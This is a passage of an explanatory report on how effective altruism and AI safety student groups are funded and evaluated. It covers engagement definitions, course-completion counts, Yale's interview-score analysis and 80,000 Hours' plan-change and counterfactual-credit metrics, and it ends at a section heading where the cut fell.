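# Measuring student groups in effective altruism and AI safety: engagement counts, Goodhart effects and other ways to evaluate

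## Student groups, their funders and the path from newcomer to career

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then act on the answer. AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The two share many people and a lot of funding. Both recruit at universities through student groups, which introduce students to the ideas and help the most interested move into related work. The students and recent graduates who run these groups are called organizers.

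Funders pay for the food, the retreats and sometimes the organizers' time, and they want to know whether a given group does any good. Any benefit mostly comes later and elsewhere, so at the end of a term funders can see only how many students finished a course, how many became deeply involved and how many say they have changed their career plans. Much of the debate about evaluating student groups is over how far to trust those counts.

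### A term at a student group

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the larger AI safety groups. It began in 2022, and its organizers describe it in *About MAIA* as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI. Most people join through an eight-week introductory fellowship, which is an unpaid reading and discussion course. According to the group's *Get Involved* page, sections of about ten students meet weekly in the club's office with two facilitators and a free dinner, and there is no homework. They discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, technical and policy responses, and careers. The fall 2026 course began in the week of September 28.

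Students can apply for membership, which normally requires the course or equivalent experience. The application takes about an hour, and the executive board decides case by case. Members get 24-hour office access, computing power for research and weekly research discussions. Every semester MAIA and its sister group at Harvard run a weekend retreat where students meet professors and people who work in the field. Outside term there is a machine-learning bootcamp. The organizers also offer to talk one-on-one with anyone curious about the course, research or careers.

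MIT AI Alignment's home page lists more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. According to the club's *Research* page, members did this work across their various research groups and institutions, so the total of 43 doesn't show how many of the papers would exist without the club.

Other AI safety groups follow a similar pattern at different sizes. The group that Georgia Tech profiled has a ten-member board, and more than 70 students take its fellowship each semester. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative opened its fall 2026 term with an interest meeting with dinner, then took applications for two introductory courses, one on AI safety and one on AI policy.

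EA groups have long worked in much the same way. *A Model of an EA Group* is a guide, aimed particularly at student groups, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that supports EA groups around the world. The guide describes starting with a stall at the freshers' fair, followed by introductory talks, discussion groups, socials, retreats and career workshops. It especially emphasizes the coffee meeting, a 30- to 60-minute conversation in which an organizer finds out what interests a newcomer and suggests something to read.

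Organizers have limited time, so they have to choose between these activities. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a weekly reading group of about 15 students became two large organizations in three months. Their introductory fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130. The organizers later listed mistakes that enrollment numbers alone would not have shown, including poor retention in MIT AI Alignment's programming and too much attention to introductory courses at the expense of more experienced members.

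### Who pays, and for what

CEA funded EA student groups until 2022, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, took over through its University Group Organizer Fellowship. *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* (Bergal and Zabel, 2022) offered money for group expenses and organizers' time at any university in the world. The funding was intended for AI safety and other specialist groups as well as EA ones. By then, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. By April 2024 it had recommended about $5.9 million to organizers through the fellowship.

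Open Philanthropy then ended its university group funding in two steps. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that responsibility for EA groups would return to CEA and that Open Philanthropy would stop offering new stipends to undergraduate organizers. Rose called the stipend decision a tough one. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organizers reported that stipends motivated them and let them work more hours, but also that people on campus often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments. The whole programme closed on July 22, 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page, which now directs AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring more people into the field. Open Philanthropy explained the handover by saying that organizers benefit from more active support than it had been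 able to give.

Student groups now have two main places to seek funding. EA groups can apply for CEA's *Group Support Grants*, which cover running expenses or a specific project but do not pay for anyone's time. The default amounts are $400 to $1,500 a year, with no fixed ceiling. AI safety groups cannot use these grants, although an EA group may spend one on an AI safety course. CEA also mentors organizers and holds retreats for them.

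AI safety groups can get funding through Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* lists "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza" among the expenses the fellowship covers. The fellowship offers stipends only to graduate students, and gives each fellow an experienced organizer as a mentor. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos promised to fund groups at about the level Open Philanthropy had, with a broadly similar bar for admission. When Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years of work, it reported that the programme had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

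The handovers changed who reads the applications more than where the money comes from. Coefficient Giving funds Kairos. MAIA also names it as a funder, and Rose described CEA as its longtime grantee. One grantmaker's standards of evidence can therefore affect groups on many campuses.

### Why funders look for early signs

*A Model of an EA Group* makes members' high-impact careers a principal goal of a student group, and treats earlier activities as valuable mainly because they lead to such careers. A first-year student who takes an introductory course may be three or four years from a first full-time job, and even further from doing important work in it. By then the organizers will have graduated, and a funder who has to decide next spring whether to renew a grant can't wait that long for results.

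Open Philanthropy surveyed people already working on the projects it ranked highest and asked what had led them there. Bergal and Zabel reported that 6–7% of the credit respondents gave to EA and EA-adjacent sources went to EA groups, and that two-thirds to three-quarters of this went to student groups. Student groups therefore received roughly 4–5% of the total, a respectable share given that the total also covered the movement's organizations, books and websites. This is a reason to fund student groups in general, but it is much less useful for judging a particular group this year, because respondents were remembering groups they had belonged to some time before, possibly under quite different organizers.

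Zabel, who wrote that part of the announcement, saw student groups' success vary substantially even among top universities, and thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. If that is right, a funder gains a lot by spotting the strong groups early. She also noted that organizing has "relatively difficult-to-measure outputs" and that her team had limited capacity for vetting.

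Kairos thinks the wait has become shorter. Its staff at first estimated that the best people they supported would take one to three years to have an impact, and now estimate five to nine months. Some students drop out of university to begin sooner. The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top 30% for Pathfinder, though Kairos concedes that it is hard to be precise about whom it includes. Even for this group, the impact comes after the term is over.

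### The stage model

A funder needs some picture of the route from newcomer to career to decide which early signs to look for. The usual picture comes from marketing. *CEA update, May 2018* records that CEA published several simple models of how the EA community works that spring. Two of them together form what can be called the stage model, in which members move from first contact, through courses and events, to deep involvement and a career.

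*The Concentric Circles model* describes the stages from newcomer to career. In it, CEA sorted people by engagement, which combines how well they know the ideas, how much they are willing to do about them and how much contact they have with the community.

| Level | Typical involvement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | None yet | Might be open to the ideas |
| Followers | A couple of hours | Gets the newsletter, has been to one or two local events |
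| Participants | A couple of days | Has tried a giving pledge or attended a regional conference |
| Contributors | Weeks or months | Has interned at an EA organization or run a local group |
| Core | A career | Works for such an organization, or earns in order to donate |
| Leadership | As for the core | Leads a major organization or the movement's thinking |

*The Funnel Model* adds movement between the circles. A business may think of its customers as a funnel, in which many people have vaguely heard of the product, fewer read about it, and fewer still buy it and come back. CEA used the same picture to ask which of its projects moved people from each level to the next. In *Models of Community Building*, it called the circles descriptive because they label people, and the funnel prescriptive because it is a plan for drawing them inwards.

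Local groups appeared in the funnel only at its top two steps, where audience members become followers and followers become participants. *A Model of an EA Group* gave them a role in later stages too. It follows a student from introduction through growing motivation and knowledge to deep engagement and finally long-term engagement, and calls the loss of people along the way "leakage". It advises organizers that getting a few people all the way through matters more than getting everybody to the next stage. Cullen O'Keefe, as president of Harvard's EA student group, included both the funnel and the group model in a list of foundational texts for fellow organizers to read before his plan for the year.

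CEA knew from the start that engagement and impact differ. It gave the example of Bill Gates, who had probably done more good than nearly everyone in the EA community but did not belong in the core because he was not very engaged with it. CEA also thought that some individuals might have many orders of magnitude more impact than others. If so, two groups with the same number of people at the same stage could differ enormously in impact.

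A more basic objection is that people may not move through stages in order. Agarwalla and Khandelwal drew on about 22 in-depth interviews, which Agarwalla and a colleague had conducted in 2019 with EAs who were considering or making a career change. One interviewee, "Daniel", read career advice from an EA organization, had very little to do with the community, and retrained as a nurse practitioner, planning to give away half his income. Another, "Edward", had known about the ideas for years before he engaged seriously in 2018. A student group's records would probably have missed Daniel and might have counted Edward as lost. The interviews can't show how common such routes are, since everyone in the sample was already considering or making a career change. However common they are, Agarwalla and Khandelwal also argue that a funnel encourages its users to measure the people who stay, because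 they are the easiest to find.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still uses a funnel model despite the criticism. In *Growing requires growth*, McCurdy (2026) describes how her team at CEA built a new six-tier funnel to track engagement across CEA's programmes. *CEA is growing again* (2026) reports that in 2025 about 58,000 people were exploring EA, 10,000 had engaged repeatedly, 4,900 were starting to take substantial action and some 2,700 were making significant contributions. Graduates of student groups' introductory fellowships count towards the 10,000, and the groups' highly engaged members count towards the 4,900. Each figure is a headcount for one year, and nobody followed a single intake through the tiers, so dividing 2,700 by 58,000 does not give a success rate. CEA also measures the last tier differently, and says that this measure leaves out donors and people whose good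 work is harder to recognize from a job title.

### Measures, proxies and targets

In this report, a measure is any quantity recorded about a group, such as attendance at a talk. A proxy is a measure used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, the number of course graduates may be a proxy for future careers. A proxy becomes a target when money, status or continued support depends on it.

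The same number can be used in different ways over time. Attendance, for example, starts as a record in an organizer's spreadsheet. It becomes a proxy when someone treats it as a sign that students are getting interested, and a target when next year's budget depends on it. *A Model of an EA Group* calls free pizza an "incredible predictor of event attendance", so an organizer who needed a higher figure could serve pizza, even if students were no more interested in the group.

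A hypothetical group shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose 60 students start its introductory fellowship and 40 finish. The organizers class 8 of them as highly engaged, meaning roughly that the ideas now shape their major decisions. Two years later, 4 of the 8 are still involved, but 2 of those 4 would have become involved without the group, through a friend, a podcast or another club.

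The organizers can truthfully report 40 graduates, 8 highly engaged members or, if they follow up later, 4 people who are still involved. Two of those 4 stayed because of the group, but the organizers can't tell which 2 from a sign-up sheet. "Still involved" might also mean having a research job or just going to one conference a year.

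## Counting engaged members and finished courses

The organizers of the hypothetical group classed 8 of their 40 graduates as highly engaged. Another committee might have counted 3 or 15 among the same students. Since 2019, the organizations that collect these figures have used at least five definitions of "highly engaged", and a student can easily meet one but not another.

### What "highly engaged" has meant

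In *Local EA group organizers survey 2019* (Moss), organizers of 176 groups estimated how many of their members were "highly engaged with the EA community", a phrase the survey did not define. Their estimates totaled 1,498 people, with a median of 6 per group. The survey team had dropped an older question about how many "members" a group had because organizers could read the word in different ways, but "highly engaged" is just as open to interpretation.

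In the *EA Survey 2019*, a survey of the whole movement by the research organization Rethink Priorities, respondents rated their own engagement on a five-level scale. The lowest level is for people who have only heard of effective altruism. Mildly engaged people might have read a few articles or spent about five hours on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Moderately engaged people might regularly attend a local group's events, and "sometimes" consider EA principles when making decisions about their career or donations. Considerably engaged people "often" consider the principles and have done things such as attending EA Global (CEA's main conference), applying for career coaching or organizing a meetup. People at the highest level are "heavily involved in the effective altruism community", perhaps leading a group or working for an EA organization, and make "heavy use"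 of the principles. Each level combines participation with being influenced by EA ideas, so people who are high on one and low on the other have to guess which level fits them.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020*, organizers sorted members into four categories by hours and actions. The lowest category requires 10 hours with EA content. Category 2 requires 50 hours and a decision in which EA ideas "played a major role", such as where to donate or what career to plan for. Category 3 requires 100 hours and one of these actions: taking the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of one's income, applying for specific internships or jobs, choosing a degree programme, or volunteering at least six hours a week on EA projects. For category 4, EA ideas must also have shaped the person's choice of current job, or the person must have added significantly to the community's understanding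 of a topic.

In *CEA grew a lot in the past year*, Dalton (2021) defined CEA's term "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs) as people who are "motivated in part by an impartial care for others", think very carefully about how best to help, and take "some significant actions to help", most likely through their careers. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of hours or membership in a group.

When CEA surveyed groups again in December 2022, it returned to measuring engagement by hours and actions. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) defines an "engaged EA" as someone with 100 hours and one of the category 3 actions who has also been to an event or met an organizer one-on-one at least twice in the past year. CEA notes that this definition differs from its HEA measure.

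On this count, the total rose from 864 in 2020 to 2,078 in 2022, and the median per group rose from 2 to 6. CEA thought it plausible that deep engagement had become easier, thanks to more accessible courses and more conferences. Some of the rise may come from a change in the question. In 2020 Rethink Priorities told organizers to include only members who had spent more than ten hours with the group, whereas in 2022 two coffee meetings were enough. More groups also gave an estimate (177, up from 133), which accounts for part of the rise in the total.

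In 2019, when the question did not define "highly engaged", groups also reported a median of 6 such members. The median fell to 2 a year later, when the question included a definition. The pandemic had disrupted groups by then, but the median number of people who engaged with a group in any way fell only from 50 to 40, so most of the drop in "highly engaged" members probably came from the change in wording.

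CEA staff used other definitions of engagement for other purposes. In *Retention in EA*, West estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,500 "Engaged EAs" worldwide. These were people who had, for example, taken the pledge or built a career largely on EA principles and were still applying them. Another CEA definition required "significant actions motivated by EA principles". According to a comment on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, over half of the EA Survey's respondents would meet that definition, while only about 10% worked for an EA organization.

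The label has since become rarer in conversation. One reply in *sofiiaf's quick takes*, a forum thread, guesses that plenty of people who are quite involved in EA wouldn't recognize "HEA". But the count goes on. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in February 2026 that groups in its pilot university programme had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, up from 36, and that other groups it supports had about 275, up from about 200. (CEA's table gives the first rise as 233%; the counts make it 133%.)

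MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, built its own measure of engagement for its summer 2026 applications. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants listed the courses, programmes and organizations they had been involved with, and said how long they had engaged with the field. They also ranked AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a reference ordering.

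### Who does the classing

Organizers know who attends but not how many podcasts a member has listened to at home, so with an hours threshold they have to guess, and many would rather not. Only about 60% of respondents answered the engagement questions in 2020, and 57% did in 2022. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether the groups that skipped the questions in 2020 were weaker than the rest.

Organizers can also interpret a question in unexpected ways. One group in the 2022 census reported 210 events in six months instead of 80 because it counted each discussion group's weekly course meeting as a separate event. Organizers who hope for funding have a reason to guess high. But when CEA emailed the groups with unusually large figures, it concluded that most of the figures were genuine and a few seemed inflated.

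Members know more about their own hours and motives, but they have to rate themselves against someone else's examples. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people near London or San Francisco, where EA Global happens more often, could more easily place themselves in the upper levels than equally engaged people elsewhere. It also checked the ratings against what people said they had done. Of those at the top level, 74% had been to an EA Global, compared with almost nobody at the mild and moderate levels. This is partly circular, since the description of the second-highest level mentions EA Global. Better evidence is that people at the top two levels were also more likely to have posted or commented on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which none of the descriptions mention. The self-rating therefore tracks activity, though Rethink Priorities warned that it may not capture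 commitment.

CEA's staff assessed individuals more carefully. According to Dalton, they judged whether someone was highly engaged by interviewing the person or finding other strong evidence, such as a job at an organization with high standards and close ties to the movement. This is probably the most accurate of the three methods for the people it reaches, but it is slow and favours people the movement already knows. When staff later checked who was still highly engaged, they first counted anyone who had a job at an EA-related organization or a community-building grant. For the others, they looked at LinkedIn, searched CEA's records or asked around. An employee of an EA charity who had lost interest would therefore have been counted without further checks, while staff would have had to investigate someone doing similar work in a government ministry.

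For its 2025 totals, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used a simpler proxy. It put everyone who attended an EA Global conference in the same tier as groups' highly engaged members, because the conference's admissions bar roughly matches the kind of person CEA has in mind for that tier. CEA says this model is meant for trends and "will be wrong at the individual level in many cases". Such errors are less likely to average out in a single student group, which has perhaps eight people in the tier.

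### Three students who are hard to class

Three hypothetical students show where the definitions differ. One attends every event and has read widely, but her plans haven't changed. Another took the course, switched to a career in biosecurity because of it and hasn't attended anything for over a year. The third has read hundreds of articles and thinks the movement is largely wrong.

| Definition | Keen attender, same plans | Changed career, left the group | Well-informed critic |
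|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey self-rating, 2019 | Moderate or considerable | Depends how she reads "engagement" | Probably left out of the analysis |
| Rethink Priorities' groups survey, 2020 | Category 1 | Not counted | Category 1 at most |
| Dalton, 2021 | No | Yes, if CEA hears of her | Possibly |
| CEA census, 2022 | No | No | No |

The keen attender stays in the lowest category of the 2020 scale however much she reads, because every higher category requires an action. But volunteering six hours a week on EA projects is a category 3 action, and helping to run the group would presumably qualify. If she joins the committee, she becomes an "engaged EA" in the 2022 sense even if her career plans haven't changed. CEA told organizers to include themselves in the count.

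The career changer is arguably the biggest success of the three, yet a survey that requires recent contact with the group leaves her out. McCurdy and Woodside, who analysed the records of Yale's EA group in early 2021, listed several reasons a student like this might lose touch with the group. She might be busy with other useful projects, or dislike the group's social atmosphere. The course might also have had a delayed effect, which she noticed only after graduating and starting work.

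Critics of effective altruism are hard to capture in the data. Rethink Priorities analysed only respondents who said they broadly subscribed to EA's basic ideas and could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists, which excluded about 360 people who said no to at least one of these. Dalton's wording can include critics, since a person can care impartially about others, think hard about how to help and act on it while rejecting effective altruism as a movement. But critics are unlikely to have the job at a closely connected organization that CEA accepted as evidence, so it would take an interview to identify them. MATS's ranking score has a similar weakness, because a well-read applicant who disagrees with the reference ordering loses points just as an ignorant one does.

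*Bad omens in current community building*, whose author and several of their friends did not become EAs, argues that the people put off by some student groups' methods are often the ones EA needs most. If that is right, a group could be losing its best prospects while its count of engaged members rises.

### What counts as finishing a course

Course completion appears to be a more reliable measure than engagement, because organizers have a sign-up sheet and each student either finished the eight weeks or didn't.

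A count of finished courses still depends on what counts as finishing. In the 2022 census, CEA asked organizers roughly how many people had "completed a multi-week introductory fellowship" run by their group that year, but set no minimum attendance. One group could therefore count a student who missed three of eight sessions while another left that student out. CEA's summary labels the answers as fellowship "participants", a word that would normally include people who quit in week two.

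The census found 114 groups that had run such a course, with a mean of 26 participants and a median of 15.5. Of these groups, 72% were at universities. CEA attributed that partly to its encouragement, as it requires new university groups in its accelerator programme to run such a course. For those groups, having some graduates may show only that they met a condition of CEA's support.

A completion rate also depends on which students the organizers count as starters. In the hypothetical group, 60 students started and 40 finished, so the rate is 67%. If the organizers exclude 10 who never came back after the first session, as people who were only looking, the rate rises to 80%, although the same 40 students finished. Yale's organizers made a different allowance when they ranked fellows, by not treating someone who dropped out for a "particularly good reason" as an ordinary dropout.

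Attendance is weak evidence that anyone learned much. A student can sit through every session and say little, and in a course with no homework, such as MIT AI Alignment's, facilitators may have only the discussion to judge by. On the 2020 scale, someone who finished an introductory course and did nothing else would normally belong in the lowest category. Rethink Priorities described a typical person with 50 hours of engagement as having taken an introductory fellowship, read 50 articles or posts and listened to ten podcast episodes.

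Completions still appeal to anyone who needs a unit of output, because they are easy to count within weeks. In a comment on CEA's 2026 growth report, a member of EA Netherlands proposed dividing an organization's spending by its introductory course completions (87 in this case), much as a software company calculates the cost of acquiring a customer. This calculation gives every graduate the same weight, including those who lose interest in the subject after the course.

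Completion figures are also easy to raise. A group can get more completions by admitting everybody, or a higher completion rate by admitting only the most committed applicants or making the application form so long that the others give up. Yale's group used to select fellows partly because it expected students to be more likely to show up if they knew they had taken somebody else's place.

In a comment on McCurdy and Woodside's analysis, an organizer described lengthening the application form after earlier fellows dropped out or disrupted discussions. Another commenter pointed out that students keen enough to complete a long form might well have become involved anyway, and the organizer decided to shorten the form. A group that kept the long form could report a better completion rate while making less difference to its members.

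### Whether early signs predict later involvement

These problems would matter less if the early numbers predicted later outcomes. Yale's EA group tested one such prediction. It had long admitted only about 15 students at a time to its fellowship and advised other groups to be selective too. Then its organizers noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in were now extremely engaged.

Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria and added up the scores. For four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, each with at most 17 fellows, McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows again by how involved they later became with the group. The group's president ranked highest, followed by its executive committee. Next were board members, regular attendees and mentors, then course facilitators. Further down were people who came to a single later event, and at the bottom were those who dropped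 out "never to be seen again".

The two rankings were then compared using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Cohort | Applicants interviewed | Rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
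| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of the four correlations was statistically significant, and two were negative. McCurdy and Woodside concluded that their scoring "failed to predict what it was intended to predict".

Several readers thought this went too far. David Moss, who also worked on the surveys above, pointed to range restriction. If only high scorers get in, their scores hardly vary, and a useful score can look useless. Another reader gave the example of professional basketball, where height is a weak predictor of pay because all the players are tall. McCurdy and Woodside accepted that this could affect some cohorts, but replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring terms. Those two cohorts should be the least affected, and they show no sign of a positive relationship either. Including the rejected applicants would not have helped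 much, because only about three had ever become involved with the group. They had all reapplied and taken the course first, and the course itself may be what makes people engaged.

The small samples are a bigger weakness. Each cohort's interval includes correlations of 0.5 or more, high enough to make the interviews well worth doing. The average correlation across the four cohorts is about −0.05, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.35 to 0.25 if each cohort had about 15 fellows and the same true correlation. That makes a strong positive relationship among admitted fellows unlikely, but a weak one is still quite possible.

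Yale's organizers planned to accept everyone above a basic standard, up to 30 people, and to promise any others a place in a later cohort. They chose this because the interviews took a lot of time and left room for bias, and two years of data had given no evidence that the scores helped. To meet the standard, applicants mostly had to fill in the form, come to the interview and have the time to take part. The standard also excluded anyone who said things that seemed "to directly contrast with EA", so a well-informed critic might not have got in.

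Even a strong correlation would have linked the interview scores only to involvement in Yale's own group. McCurdy and Woodside chose that outcome partly because it was the easiest to use, and they conceded that a ranking with the president at the top favours people who like management. The same ranking would put the career changer who left near the bottom. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* instead compares application answers with mentors' ratings of fellows' research, skills, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. These ratings are closer to the work itself, but a student group usually has no such mentors.

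In the 2019 EA Survey, most respondents who had joined at least three years earlier rated themselves at one of the top two engagement levels, and newer members were less likely to. This may be because people become more engaged over time, in which case a count at the end of students' first term will miss many who become highly engaged later. But Rethink Priorities also noted that people who never became engaged may have left and stopped answering surveys. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

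People who have already acted on the ideas seem to stay. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* found that 95.3% of people at CEA events who said they had taken "significant action" were still involved by at least one of several proxies. Todd (2020) gave an almost identical estimate in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*. The bar for still being involved was low, however, since reading a single EA Forum post while logged in was enough. To know how much the early action added, one would also need the retention rate for attendees who had taken none.

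## Counting career changes and deciding who gets the credit

A career change looks like better evidence than a finished course, because it is much closer to what funders hope to get from a student group. It is also harder to observe, and at the end of a term organizers can mostly record changes in students' career plans.

### From a stated plan to finished work

Suppose 20 members of a group say they now intend to work on AI safety. Over the next two years, 14 of them apply for a suitable job or graduate programme, 10 accept an offer, and 5 finish research or other work that people in the field use. The organizers could count anywhere from 5 to 20 career changes, depending on which of these steps they require.

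80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organization, has probably made the best-documented attempt to draw that line, and has published its totals along with a long list of its own mistakes. It works mainly through a website, a podcast and one-on-one advice, not as a student group. Its staff had far more time for the problem than student organizers do, but they still had to replace the measure more than once. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, also adopted the measure, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

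80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes". Under the 2015 rule in its *New definition of a significant plan change*, staff recorded one when someone told them that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. An academic who switched from maths to economics counted, and so did someone who kept the same career but started giving away an extra 10% of their income. Staff did not count someone who became convinced that a different cause was more pressing but did nothing differently.

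The rule requires only a stated intention. One of its examples is a person who had no idea what to do and has now settled on a specific path. A student group that copied the rule could count many first-years that way, most of whom would have settled on a path by graduation anyway.

Intentions can take a long time to turn into work. In 2017 80,000 Hours estimated that, among the people whose career changes it rated highest, 30% had not yet passed a major milestone such as an offer from a graduate programme. Another 30% had passed one but were still building up skills, and 40% had started to have an impact. In 2016 it had put 72% in the last category. It attributed the drop to more people aiming for research, who usually need graduate school first. A student group whose members enter PhD programmes will have less finished work to report for several years than one whose members join charities.

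The number of career changes recorded also depends on how hard someone looks for them. In 2018 80,000 Hours took several prominent survey appeals off its website, and the number of people filling in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909. 80,000 Hours recorded 145 fewer small career changes that year and thought the main reason was reduced tracking. An organizer who phones every graduate of the group will probably find more career changes than one who sends a single email.

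### How 80,000 Hours kept revising its count

Before 2015, 80,000 Hours counted anyone whose confidence in pursuing some path, cause or next step had shifted by 20% or more because of its work. Staff found a 20% shift hard to measure. Read literally, the rule also covered a person who went from 80% to 100% sure of an existing plan, though staff never counted such cases. The 2015 definition was easier to apply because staff judged whether a change was an improvement, and whether it would have happened anyway, in a separate evaluation every year or two. By the end of 2015 they had counted 453 changes, according to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*.

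Total impact was then supposed to equal the number of changes times their average value. The number alone is a poor guide to growth in impact if the average is falling, as it was in 2016. New changes rose about sixfold that year, from 245 to 1,465, but 80,000 Hours put more than half of the 1,465 in its lowest band, and the number in the highest band rose only from 11 to 19.

80,000 Hours had a second figure that corrected for some of this, which it called impact-adjusted significant plan changes. Staff scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10 and added up the scores. On that figure, 2016 was about three and a half times as good as 2015, and 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that its costs per point had fallen almost threefold since its previous review. In 2017 staff became more confident that some changes rated 10 were worth perhaps 100 times as much as a change rated 1, so they extended the scale to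 100 and 1,000. A year later they stopped tracking the 0.1s, which made up very little of the total. The 2018 scale looked roughly like this:

| Score | Typical change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or switching major without knowing how it will work out |
| 10 | Taking a junior job at an EA nonprofit, or starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, or having a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year in order to donate |
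| 1,000 | Similar to 100, with about ten times the impact (one case by 2018) |

Each score combined a guess at how likely the change was to happen without 80,000 Hours with a guess at how much more good the person would do because of it. Most of the results a student group can show within a year or two would score 1 or 10.

The points caused trouble when staff used them to set goals. Staff planned to triple the yearly total in 2017 but dropped the goal halfway through the year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the planned projects were better at producing small career changes, large changes took one to three years to appear, and the points undervalued the large ones.

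The total fell from 2,211 points in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, even though the number of new changes rated 100 rose from 2 to 10. It fell mainly because 2017 included a change rated 1,000 and 2018 did not. Without that change, the total would have risen by about 30%.

The most damaging finding came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, who contacted some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than the one described in the review. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organization's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours staff rechecked their records, five of the roughly 20 changes rated 100 or more that they had recorded by 2018 failed the new standard.

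80,000 Hours staff concluded that they had been too quick to credit themselves with causing career changes, especially among people who already had ties to the EA community and could have got help there. Student groups should worry about this more than 80,000 Hours did, since nearly all the groups' members have such ties. *Our mistakes* also admits that the ratings were sometimes inconsistent and that many donors didn't find the points useful, although 80,000 Hours had featured them in a fundraising appeal.

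In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time employee's year designing two replacements. The quicker one, the "criteria-based plan change", requires a person to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 met these criteria.

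For the most valuable changes, staff wrote detailed case studies and expressed the results in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). A DIPY is a year of work from the most productive part of a career, adjusted for how valuable the work is and discounted if it comes later. Unlike a headcount, DIPYs can distinguish someone who starts a career two years early from someone who would otherwise never have started it.

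But DIPYs took hundreds of hours to compile, and the results lagged by years. Raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier scores. Staff also did most of the interviews, and people may overstate how much an organization helped them when its own staff are asking. The yield was also small. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 188 criteria-based changes for 2020 but only 12 new top changes, and removed one older top change after re-evaluating it.

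By its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours no longer relied on a single number and weighed surveys, case studies and usage data against one another. It began the review's summary with usage, reporting that podcast listening had doubled since 2020 and clicks on job vacancies had tripled. 80,000 Hours (2025) described focusing harder on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do. That presumably changes which career moves its staff would rate highly, so even perfectly consistent scores from 2015 would be hard to compare with new ones.

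### What would have happened anyway

In the hypothetical group, 10 members accepted a job or a graduate place. If 6 of them would have ended up in the same position without the group, it gets counterfactual credit for the other 4.

The organizers have to estimate this, perhaps by asking each member how likely the change would have been without the group. Suppose five members answer 80% and the other five answer 40%. The expected credit is then 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6, which is again 4. Counting everyone who meets a threshold as a full change can overstate the credit. If all 266 people in 80,000 Hours' survey had been at the 30% minimum, the expected credit would have been only about 80 changes.

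People who change careers after getting advice would often have had a slightly worse version of the same career without it. In one 80,000 Hours case study, Caleb W was a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who already wanted to work on reducing existential risk. After getting advice, he started a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University. He thought there was an under 50% chance that he would have been on that path anyway. Otherwise, he expected that he would have been on a less prestigious course in New Zealand or still in government, aiming for the same kind of work. 80,000 Hours can therefore take credit only for the difference between the path he took and the one he would have taken without its advice.

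Programmes may also just speed up career changes that people would have made anyway. Michael Page, a former lawyer who went into AI policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move forward by two years. If each of the roughly 3,200 plan changes in the 2017 review redirected a 30-year career, 80,000 Hours had influenced 96,000 years of work, but if each was a two-year speed-up, it had influenced only 6,400. For the hypothetical group, the 4 careers it can claim would amount to 120 years of work on the first assumption and 8 on the second.

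In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) said that allowing for these possibilities could cut the value of a career change by 80% or more, or by 20% or less. An organisation could therefore get four times as much credit for one person as for another in an identical job, purely because of a judgement about what each would have done otherwise.

Credit can also be negative. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded five cases in which it thought it had made someone's impact worse, and it believed there were more. In one advising call before 2019, the adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to further their career, and a survey that year might well have counted this as a success. The advisee later regretted publishing it, because it may have laid some of the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

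### When several programmes claim the same person

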